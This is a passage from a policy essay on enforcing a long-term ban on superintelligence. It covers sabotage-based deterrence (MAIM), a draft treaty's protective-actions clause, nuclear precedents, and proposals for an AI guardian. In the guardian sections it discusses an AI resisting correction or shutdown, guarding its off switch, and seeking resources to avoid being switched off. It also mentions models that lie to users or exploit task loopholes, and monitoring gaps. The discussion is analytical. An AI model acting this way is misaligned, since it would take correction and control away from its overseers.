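The best-known version of this idea is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper does not propose a ban. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

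The argument begins with a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens the government's survival, so it would rather wreck the project than wait. It spies on the rival's laboratories and prepares ways to disrupt them. When the project comes too close, the government starts with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that fails, it can escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A rival that expects this response has good reason not to race.

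Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to attack a rival's AI project before the rival has used its system, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their main example of a project worth attacking is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, discuss red lines, allow inspections, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take alarm. They expect MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify, but a ban would need the threat to last much longer.

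*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent). The second is that China would then mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the third is that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). Their product is about 25 percent. Delaney thinks that whether such a stand-off could last for years or decades depends on verification, because a government that cannot check on its rival has a reason to cheat first.

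### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft attaches a similar threat to an explicit ban with inspections. Article XII lets any member take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The target can be a member, a country that never joined, or a private group. The actions can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, governments must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

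Several clauses are meant to keep an attack from growing into a war. The attacker must publish a statement giving its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government, and it must stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate and not to treat a measured attack as aggression. The Executive Council reviews each attack and can call for sanctions against a member that abused the article.

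That review comes after the attack, since Article XII does not require a member to get the Council's approval first. As long as the Council consists only of the United States and China, it could hardly find against either of them. The promise not to retaliate is also least believable between these two countries, where it matters most. An American president would have to accept a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas as a legitimate act, and China's leaders would have to accept an American strike on a data centre in China.

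Countries outside the agreement have not accepted its terms, and international law offers little justification for attacking them. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. Scher and colleagues answer that states take such actions whether or not they are legal. They think writing the threat down makes it clearer and gives other members some grounds for objecting to its misuse.

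### When a threat is enough

A threat can only work if other governments can detect a violation, decide what to do and act before the violator's breakout time runs out.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s would take about twelve days to complete a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a government accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. A challenge inspection then needs the Council's consent, and access can take up to 24 hours. If everyone noticed the run at once and the Council agreed immediately, inspectors would arrive on the sixth day, leaving six days to confirm the violation, choose a response and carry it out. If it took a week to notice the run, inspectors would arrive after it had finished. Governments may skip these steps in an emergency, but they would then be attacking on unconfirmed evidence.

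Cheating must also be a bad bet. Suppose a government values a successful secret project at 10 and loses 1 if others stop it. If the chance of being stopped is p, the attempt is worth 10 × (1 − p) − p on average, which is negative only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. The table shows how the required chance falls as the penalty rises.

| Gain from success | Penalty if stopped | Chance of being stopped must exceed |
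|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 50 | 17% |

The first row fits best if sabotage only destroys the forbidden project, because the government then ends up without the project, as if it had never tried. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses the standard terms for the two ways to deter an attempt. Deterrence by denial convinces a government that its attempt will fail, and deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the loss of the project. Punishment lowers the required chance of success, but leaders are least likely to carry out threats to bomb power grids or start a general war.

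The threat is also less likely to preserve a ban the longer the ban has to last, because every attempt to break it must be stopped. If each attempt independently had exactly a 10 in 11 chance of being stopped, at least one of the first eight would be more likely than not to succeed.

### Limits set by breakout time

If governments cannot react much faster, a ban can slow violators down. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and to enrich uranium with no more than about 5,000 centrifuges. Negotiators chose these limits so that Iran would need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. That would give other governments time to notice and respond.

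A proposal published in September 2026 would set the limits of an AI ban in the same way. It defines dangerous AI as AI that can do AI research entirely on its own or help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from what is legal to what is dangerous. The margin is wider than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. If an estimated three years turned out to be one, governments would still have time to act.

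Under this approach, regulators could allow a stronger model if they also allowed fewer chips. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, regulators could order companies to destroy their best models and go back to weaker ones. The proposal suggests destroying OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at the outset, on the grounds that models this good at research already speed up the development of better ones.

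Two to three years would be hard to reach by the proposal's estimates. It puts fully autonomous AI research only one to two years away at the current pace, and the best public models six to eight months behind the leading private ones. Nobody can recall the public models, so destroying the private ones would add about six to eight months, for a total of roughly one and a half to two and two-thirds years. Strict chip limits would have to provide the remaining time.

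Breakout time, the time a violator would need to build a dangerous model, would also shrink. Iran could improve its centrifuges, and the nuclear deal restricted research on better ones, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stayed the same. The compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. If compute is what limits a violator and algorithms improve threefold a year, a three-year breakout time falls to one year after one year and to four months after two. If restrictions on research held progress to 1.1-fold a year, the drop from three years to one would take more than eleven years. Regulators would have to keep tightening the compute limits either way, but slower progress would let them do it at a pace that might be politically acceptable.

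### What attacks on weapons programmes have achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq lost its most obvious route to plutonium, but then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. By 1990 that programme employed thousands of people, and inspectors had missed it. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made the government more determined to get one. The programme ended after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with far greater powers.

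A similar raid on Syria worked better. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria did not rebuild it. Syria fell into civil war four years later, so it is hard to say how long the raid alone would have kept it from rebuilding.

Sabotage has caused shorter delays. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds around 2010. MIRI estimates that the worm affected 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and later installed many more.

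The 2015 deal slowed Iran's nuclear program more than Stuxnet did, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. By 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks. Many of the limits would have expired after ten to fifteen years in any case. Setting limits by breakout time worked while the parties followed the deal, but it could not keep them in it.

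On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later American bombers struck three of them, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In February 2026, with the uranium still unverified, the United States and Israel attacked again in a much larger campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

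Attacks on nuclear programmes have usually delayed them and seldom ended them. The strikes on Iran also left the attackers able to see much less of its programme, which is a serious drawback for a ban that relies on inspection. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 the American government considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, and decided against it. The precedents therefore support threats against a small country outside an AI ban much better than threats between the United States and China. MIRI cites Iran and North Korea as examples of how the world can treat a country that defies a norm against a dangerous technology, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

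### Disputes over whether deterrence would work

Critics doubt that governments could see enough of a rival's AI work to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. A sudden improvement in algorithms might leave no sign that a satellite or a spy could detect in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects need enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat, and that security at most AI companies is lax. This is a fair answer for today's projects, but it becomes weaker as dangerous AI takes less compute to build.

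MIRI objects that MAIM's red line is too late and too unclear. Companies are gradually handing research over to AI. The share of Google DeepMind's code changes that still need human help, about 88 percent in October 2026, could fall to 70, 50 and 20 percent without any month looking like the moment to attack. MIRI also fears that once AI research is fully automated, the remaining steps to superintelligence might happen too fast for anyone to respond.

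Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give such a process months or years. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. If other signals fail, the first minor acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

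An AI ban largely avoids this dispute because it can draw the line much earlier. MIRI recommends triggers such as making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place, which outsiders can see more easily than a model's abilities. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s is a clear violation whatever its owner uses it for. But it may be years from producing anything dangerous, and leaders would find it harder to justify bombing it than bombing a nearly finished superintelligence.

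Critics also doubt that an attack would succeed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises an earlier critique written with two colleagues at RAND. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI adds that developers save copies of a model during training, so corrupting a run destroys only the work done since the last good copy. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept developing AI at a slower pace.

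A violator can make attacks less effective by spreading its chips out. Suppose it needs 10,000 chips for a month and divides them evenly among 100 sites. If an attack at the start of the run destroys 90 of the sites, the remaining 1,000 chips can still finish in ten months, provided distributed training works well enough. To stop the run, the attackers would have to find the last ten sites in that time, when the violator knows they are looking.

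Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on defence, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to other governments. They also point out that other states could block the supply of advanced AI chips for months or years. These effects are enough for a strategy meant to gain a few years, but a ban is meant to prevent superintelligence altogether, so it fails even if a rival builds superintelligence later than it otherwise would have.

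Mazarr's most serious objection in the RAND critique is that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and may start a war over ambiguous evidence. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that sabotage lacks features that made nuclear deterrence stable, such as certain retaliation and a clear idea of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM needs neither, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a project no matter who would carry it out. They think the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A verified ban has an advantage over MAIM here, because inspectors could settle some suspicions before anyone acted on them.

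Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants to protect those projects by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, argue for a more resilient AI industry in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). These measures might well make a race less likely to end in war, but they would be bad for a ban, because inspectors may miss hidden or hardened data centres and a protective action might not reach them.

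### A threat that nobody carries out for decades

A successful ban would give governments no occasion to use force, and their ability to use it might fade. The capacity for cyber sabotage would probably fade first. An attack on a data centre usually exploits flaws in particular software, and the tool stops working when the owner fixes the flaw or replaces the system. Governments cannot display such tools as they do missiles, because the target would learn what to fix. After twenty years without an attack, a potential violator would have little idea whether a government could still carry out its threat of sabotage, and the government itself might not know.

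Better security would have the same effect. Barnett and Scher note that a regime based on sabotage needs AI projects secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so secure that rival states cannot watch and disrupt them. Companies have strong reasons to improve their defences beyond that level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very hard to sabotage, the threat would rest on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Leaders would have no proportionate response to a small violation and might do nothing.

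The targets would also change as algorithms improved. A dangerous project would at first need a large site, perhaps far from any town, but later the same work might fit in a single room of an office block. Article XII requires attackers to limit harm to civilians where practical, so a strike that was proportionate in the first decade could be very hard to justify in the third.

Leaders' willingness to act is harder to measure. In 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. When the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013, he did not strike and instead accepted a deal under which Syria gave up its declared stockpile. Syria kept some of its weapons and used sarin again in 2017, and the United States then launched missiles at a Syrian air base. Only a year had passed between Obama's threat and his decision not to strike.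 A president in 2050 would inherit a threat made by people long out of office, over a technology whose dangers nobody had seen.

A government might also use force too readily. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had kept its chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Later searches found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Under an AI ban, most alarms would be false, and a government with other grievances against the accused country might not wait for a second check. One mistaken attack could persuade other members that Article XII was a cover for ordinary war, and they might leave the ban or start hiding their chips.

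Nuclear deterrence is the main evidence that a threat can last without being carried out. No state has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet the threat remains credible. To keep it credible, crews train constantly and governments spend heavily. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion between 2025 and 2034. The weapons' effects are well known from the bombing of two cities and about two thousand tests, and everyone would recognise the kind of attack they deter. The threat behind an AI ban would have to stay credible with a much smaller budget, an ambiguous trigger and no demonstration of the harm it is meant to prevent.

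Governments could slow the decline by rehearsing, for example in an annual exercise that takes officials from a simulated detection to a decision and records how long each step takes. If the total exceeded the estimated breakout time, they would know that they could no longer carry out the threat in time. They could publish the result to reassure cautious members, but this would show potential violators exactly how much time they had.

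Milder penalties would probably last longer than threats of force. MIRI expects the export controls in its draft agreement to gradually shrink the chip stocks of countries that don't join. Export controls require no dramatic decision by a leader, and customs officers would stay in practice by applying them every day. The controls would be weakest against China and the United States, which could make their own chips, and against a violator who needed only a few dozen chips.

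## An AI guardian that prevents superintelligence

Threats, inspections and export controls all depend on people, who retire, lose interest and change their minds. An AI guardian, an advanced AI tasked with preventing anyone from building superintelligence, might avoid this weakness. If it worked as intended, it would monitor as carefully after eighty years as at the start, even if politicians had forgotten why the ban existed. It could also act within minutes, whereas the MIRI draft gives an accused government five days just to explain itself.

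### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described the best-known proposal for an AI guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He wanted to delay the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology driven by AI far more intelligent than people, until people knew how to make it turn out well.

Goertzel assumed that an ordinary ban would fail. If the United States stopped developing AI, he argued, China and Russia would see this as an opportunity. He also expected technology to let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and imagined a few hundred disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. He thought regulators were too slow to keep up.

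His nanny would be "mildly superhuman", although he suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would use worldwide surveillance systems and control factories, self-driving cars and a huge force of robots. It would choose the actions it calculated would best serve an explicit list of goals.

Several of these goals would restrain the nanny itself. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misread its goals. Other goals would have it help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

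Goertzel chose the nanny's 200-year term arbitrarily. If nobody had learned to build a safe superintelligence by then, people could launch the nanny again. If somebody learned after 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180, which he thought tolerable because the nanny would keep people alive and comfortable. In 2011 he considered a permanent restraint on technology undesirable. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) covers both a nanny that delays the Singularity and one that prevents it forever. Only the permanent version matches a ban with no planned end, but even 200 years is longer than almost any national constitution has lasted.

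Some of the nanny's goals conflict. It must eventually hand over to a more intelligent AI, but it must also block technology that threatens its work, and a more intelligent AI is the clearest example. Researchers would need permission to study superintelligence for two centuries without building one, and the nanny would decide where study ended and building began. The rule about majorities could also undo the ban. If most people came to want superintelligence after 50 years, the nanny would have to choose between their wishes and its mandate, and Goertzel doesn't say how large a "strong majority" is.

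Goertzel believed that a determined effort could produce an AI nanny in a couple of decades, but he conceded several dangers. Nobody can specify its goals precisely, and it might misinterpret even an instruction to consider that it was misinterpreting them. Its builders might secretly program it to obey only them, a risk he thought an open, international and democratic project would reduce. Somebody might also discover a fatal flaw soon after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and he answered this objection only with "Oops." He called the idea odious but compared it to government, which he considered odious but necessary.

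### Narrower guardians

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. It sorts the global solutions into four groups: preventing advanced AI altogether, letting the first superintelligent AI prevent all others, relying on many AIs to police one another, and having people merge with AI. An AI ban belongs to the first group and a guardian to the second, so a ban that relies on a guardian has to permit one system of the kind it forbids.

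The guardian need not be as powerful as Goertzel's. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI. Above that is an AI with vast data and ready-made solutions but limited ability to reason about new problems. They suggest that its size would stop it from leaking onto the internet, and that building it from many opaque parts would make it hard for it to improve itself. The other two levels are a network of narrow AIs, each good at one kind of task, that acts as a police force, and, at the top, Goertzel's nanny.

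The second level also includes an "AI king", a computer simulation of a human brain running much faster than a real one. It would start with human values but give one person's mind power over everybody else. Nobody can simulate a human brain this way.

In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed a guardian with a smaller task. His "gatekeeper", as summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), is a superintelligence that interferes as little as necessary to prevent anyone from creating another. People would live with helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technological progress would be "forever stymied". Even this narrow task could restrict a great deal of research, because much of it might lead to a second superintelligence. Tegmark also describes a world, named after Orwell's *1984*, in which a human surveillance state bans certain AI research.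 Both worlds block superintelligence permanently, but people run the second system and could in principle abandon it.

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin tries to avoid building a superintelligence at all. He argues that general AI must not exist, because nobody can prove it safe, but also that it must exist, because only a powerful AI could stop everyone else from building one. To resolve this contradiction, he proposes a system that gets its power from data and specialised programs instead of general intelligence. Its "AI police" would run in every research centre capable of forbidden work and look for early signs of it. Turchin compares this to Palantir software that police in New Orleans used to identify possible offenders from their social networks.

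| Guardian | Intelligence | What it prevents | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes | Any technology that threatens its work | Within 200 years, or never in one 2012 version |
| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Superintelligent | A second superintelligence | Never |
| Data-driven AI | Vast knowledge, limited reasoning | Other dangerous AIs | No date set |
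| Turchin's AI police | Specialised programs | Unauthorised AI research and other global dangers | No date set |

### Why an AI could keep a rule in force

Goertzel expected the nanny to keep its goals because it would have no motive to change them. "Power corrupts", he argued, is a fact about human psychology that need not apply to a machine. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a fuller case in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that once AI can do whatever people can, it will be technically possible to build an institution that pursues fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs so entrenched that later people cannot practically change it. They do not propose a guardian, and their argument would apply just as well to a dictator's goals.

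The argument that an AI guardian could keep its goals over the long run starts with data storage. Computers can copy data exactly, and error-correcting codes repair the occasional damaged bit. Suppose an archive keeps ten copies of the guardian's goals in different places, each copy has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any year, and the archive replaces lost copies annually. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20. Ordinary decay would therefore not be a problem, though a war or a deliberate order could still destroy every copy at once.

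A rule's meaning can change while the rule stays in force, as the meaning of "intoxicating" did when Congress legalised weak beer in 1933. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest that the institution could keep a complete copy of an AI that understood the founders' intentions, or perhaps a simulation of a founder's brain, and consult it about each new question. This would make the answers more consistent, though not necessarily right. An AI from 2030 might have to decide in 2130 whether a new kind of brain implant counted as superintelligence. It would have to study the implant first, and its judgements may gradually change as it keeps learning.

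To limit this drift, the institution could regularly restart its working copies from the stored original and have several copies check each decision. If three copies each made a mistake in 1 decision in 1,000, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong only about 3 times in a million. But copies of the same AI have the same flaws. A disguise that fooled one copy would probably fool them all, so in such cases a majority would be wrong about as often as a single copy. Guardians of different designs would share fewer flaws, much like the separate guarantee processors that Aarne and Petrie suggest for rival blocs, but somebody would have to decide which design was right when they disagreed.

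The third part of the argument is that human leaders die and their successors may want different things, while an AI can move to new hardware indefinitely and never needs a successor. This is an advantage over an inspectorate, which has to train and persuade each new generation. But the guardian would need chips, electricity and repairs. If people supplied these, a later generation could stop.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Most of the difficulty lies in that assumption. Governments that can switch the guardian off can end its enforcement at any time, but giving up that power means handing the guardian final authority over whether superintelligence is built, and possibly over much else.

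No precedent supports the argument, since no computer system has run for even a century. But a guardian enforcing an AI ban would need to last far less than a million years. Over 50 years, storing its goals would be easy, and frequent restarts might keep drift small. It would be harder to keep the guardian ahead of anything that violators could build.

Goertzel compared the nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. That comparison holds only while nobody can secretly build an AI equal to the nanny. Suppose building one took 10^28 FLOP at the launch, an illustrative figure, and the nanny slowed algorithmic progress so that this requirement fell only 1.1-fold a year. After 50 years it would be about 117 times lower, and a violator would need about 2,700 H100s for a year. After 200 years it would be about 190 million times lower, and a single H100 could finish in 15 hours.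 Progress would probably reach some limit before then, but nobody knows where. A nanny with a 200-year mandate would therefore have to stop relevant research almost completely, improve itself, or watch every capable chip on Earth.

### Whether a guardian would need alignment first

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the institute that became MIRI, objected in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that the nanny does not avoid the problem of alignment, which is making an AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, they thought programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in a "friendly" superintelligence, meaning one that respects human values.

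The nanny has to understand what people mean by its instructions and apply them to situations its designers never imagined. It has to use its robots and cameras only for its assigned purposes and accept correction when it is wrong. These are the central problems of alignment, and giving the AI a protective purpose does not make any of them easier.

Goertzel replied that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. The nanny would not rewrite itself, so its builders could leave that problem unsolved. That probably makes the nanny easier to build than a friendly superintelligence, but a system that controlled the world's robots could do enormous harm without ever improving itself. One misreading of "threatens its ability to carry out its other goals" might be enough, since the phrase could be read to cover the nanny's critics.

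Building the nanny's restrictions into an AI is also technically difficult, as Goertzel partly anticipated. He expected advanced AI to come from designs like OpenCog, the project he worked on, in which engineers write the goals down explicitly. He thought adding the restrictions to such a system would not be a great problem, but conceded that the problem might be more serious for an AI whose designers poorly understood its internal workings, such as one that closely imitated the human brain. Developers also poorly understand the internal workings of today's leading models, and they cannot write "do not modify your goals" into a trained model as a line of code. They have to train the restriction in and then test whether the model obeys it, and tests cannot cover every situation the model will meet over 200 years.

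The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal-seeking AI would try to gain resources and protect itself. Goertzel replied that this applied only to AIs competing with others of similar power. That answer seems too quick, because even an AI without rivals has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve its goals if it stops running. The nanny's instructions to prevent threats to its work strengthen that reason. Turchin and colleagues expect that any first advanced AI would find military infrastructure useful, partly to stop people from switching it off.

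The objection puts supporters of a ban in an awkward position. Many of them want the ban because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. While that is true, a highly intelligent guardian is itself the danger. If it stops being true, the guardian becomes feasible but the main reason for the ban becomes weaker. (Some reasons would remain, such as the risk that one government would use an obedient superintelligence to rule the others.)

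Researchers might reach an intermediate stage where they can control an AI strong enough to police the world but cannot control a superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues think it might be possible to find this "Goldilocks" path, but nobody has shown that it exists. The guardian would have to outwit skilled people backed by governments, while its overseers would have to be able to tell whether it was misleading them.

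### Building a guardian under a ban

Building a guardian of the kind Goertzel or Tegmark describes would break the ban that the guardian was supposed to enforce. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much training compute as the MIRI draft allows, and a system much more intelligent than people would probably take more, at least with current methods. The ban would need an exemption for the guardian project, which would keep a large group of experts in practice at the work that other governments had forbidden.

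The exemption would also alarm every country that did not control the project. Turchin and colleagues warn that if one country builds an AI designed to stop all others, its rivals may see the project as preparation for an act of war and attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons. They compare this to Herman Kahn's doomsday machine, a bomb able to kill everyone, whose construction could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. Article XII of the MIRI draft would allow a government with credible evidence of an unauthorised guardian project to bomb it.

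Goertzel accepted that launching an AI nanny would require either cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party imposing it on everyone else. Turchin and colleagues think doing so may require a united world government, which they consider unlikely to appear peacefully under present conditions. They suggest that a frightening accident, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecked infrastructure, might persuade countries to hand the task to the United Nations. Turchin also describes a violent route, in which a nuclear power's intelligence agency would use narrow AI to gain a decisive military advantage, take over the world and install the AI police. He calls this plan potentially immoral and does not recommend it. He thinks the advantage might last no more than a year, and that a government that overestimated it could start a world war.

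Governments that cooperated closely enough to build a joint guardian could probably also run a joint inspectorate. The case for adding the guardian is that their agreement may not last. A guardian built during a brief consensus, perhaps after an accident, would keep enforcing the ban after the consensus ended. The MIRI draft's inspectors could not do that, since they need funding and permission every year.

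For the same reason, the choice of mandate would matter a great deal. Whoever wrote it would decide what counts as superintelligence, whether people may enhance their own brains, and what the guardian may do to a country that resists. Goertzel's version would also decide many questions unrelated to AI, because it would require the guardian to end scarcity and involuntary death. Tegmark's gatekeeper has a much better mandate for an AI ban, because it has fewer goals to misinterpret and because a country that wanted only protection from superintelligence would not have to accept a ruler as well. But even the gatekeeper would need to know what every well-equipped laboratory was doing.

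An error in the mandate could be permanent, since a guardian strong enough to resist a hostile government could also resist a government trying to correct it. An expiry date would limit the damage to 200 years, and an off switch could end it much sooner. For example, the United States and China could each hold a key, with both needed to turn the guardian off. That would give the ban the same protection as the MIRI draft's amendment rule. The switch would work only if the guardian never interfered with it, which again depends on its alignment.

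### How near the narrow version is

The narrow version depends less on solving alignment, and parts of it already exist as tools for inspectors, who decide what to do about each alarm. These tools would become a guardian only if governments let them respond to alarms automatically, for instance by cutting off a building's electricity or disabling its chips.

False alarms are an obstacle to that step. In the earlier example of a million monitored sites, an automatic guardian would shut down about 1,000 innocent businesses and hospitals in one sweep, or about 50 with a weaker second check. Inspectors can apologise and leave after a false alarm, but patients may die if a hospital loses power.

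Turchin assumed that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged behind, which would leave time to build a police force from specialised programs. That assumption is out of date, because the systems that can now read code, compare documents and plan an investigation are general models, which already help to build new AI. Specialised detectors can still flag a suspicious signal, but a police force able to judge whether a research project was forbidden would probably run on general models and have the same problems.

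One of those problems is keeping them within limits. METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring even though the company controlled the models, the computers and the logs. A worldwide police force would run on machines in many countries, some belonging to governments that wanted it to fail. It would also have access to the laboratories most useful to a misbehaving AI. Turchin worries about a similar weakness, a "blind spot in its center", where a centralised system fails to watch itself. He suggests a decentralised network or general transparency as possible remedies but develops neither.

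Rare errors would also add up. If the agents in such a force exceeded their authority in only 1 action in 100,000 and together took ten million actions a day, they would commit 100 violations a day, and people would have to find the serious ones. Restricting what the agents can do would help more than improving their average behaviour. Governments could let them take steps that an official can reverse within hours, such as requesting an inspection or delaying the renewal of a chip licence, and require human approval for anything that destroys equipment or cuts off power.

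## The cost in surveillance and concentrated power

The officials or AI agents enforcing a ban would have to watch people and computers, possibly more of them every year. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI.

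### From cheaper training to a police state

Matthew Barnett's argument starts with the cost of training. By one estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^24 over thirty years of learning. Barnett inferred that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits training. He put the price of that much computing at about $1 million in 2023.

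The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. Even a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade if chips kept improving. Algorithms were improving faster, and much of that progress came from small experiments and ideas that researchers shared online. To stop that progress, he wrote, governments would need worldwide monitoring and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech.

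He also expected governments to cheat, because AI that could replace human workers might make one country richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive repeated international efforts to abolish them because they are profitable for the countries that run them. Only a world government could remove the temptation to cheat, and creating one might mean war with states that refused to join.

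Matthew Barnett called his conclusion uncertain and accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. In 2023 he saw no firm evidence that such a catastrophe was imminent, partly because GPT-4, then the leading model, seemed to understand ordinary morality well. Scher and colleagues point to newer models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Readers who find that evidence alarming will tolerate much more surveillance than Barnett would.

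### How the premises have held up

The claim about falling costs looks stronger than it did in 2023, as long as research continues. Matthew Barnett relied on an estimate for image recognition, in which the compute needed halved every nine months, a drop of about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for language models now range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. But all these rates come from years of rapidly growing investment, which a ban would largely end.

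The claim that only a world government could stop cheating looks weaker. Countries would have more reason to act together against a country building superintelligence, which would endanger them, than against a tax haven, which costs them some revenue. Most countries also depend on imported AI chips, and the MIRI draft would use that dependence to pressure them without a world government. It has no comparable leverage over the United States or China, but those two are also the least likely to submit to a world government, so they would have to be persuaded either way.

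Matthew Barnett acknowledged a third possibility, that governments might let a ban lapse if keeping it required a police state. His argument would then show that a long ban is infeasible, and the danger would be superintelligence rather than a police state.

### Who would be watched, and when

The number of people under surveillance would depend on how many chips a dangerous training run needed. In the illustration used earlier, such a run takes about 3,200 H100s working for a year today. The table shows when enforcers would have to start monitoring each group if the requirement fell threefold or 1.1-fold a year.

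| Who is watched | Roughly how many | What inspectors would check | At 3-fold progress | At 1.1-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
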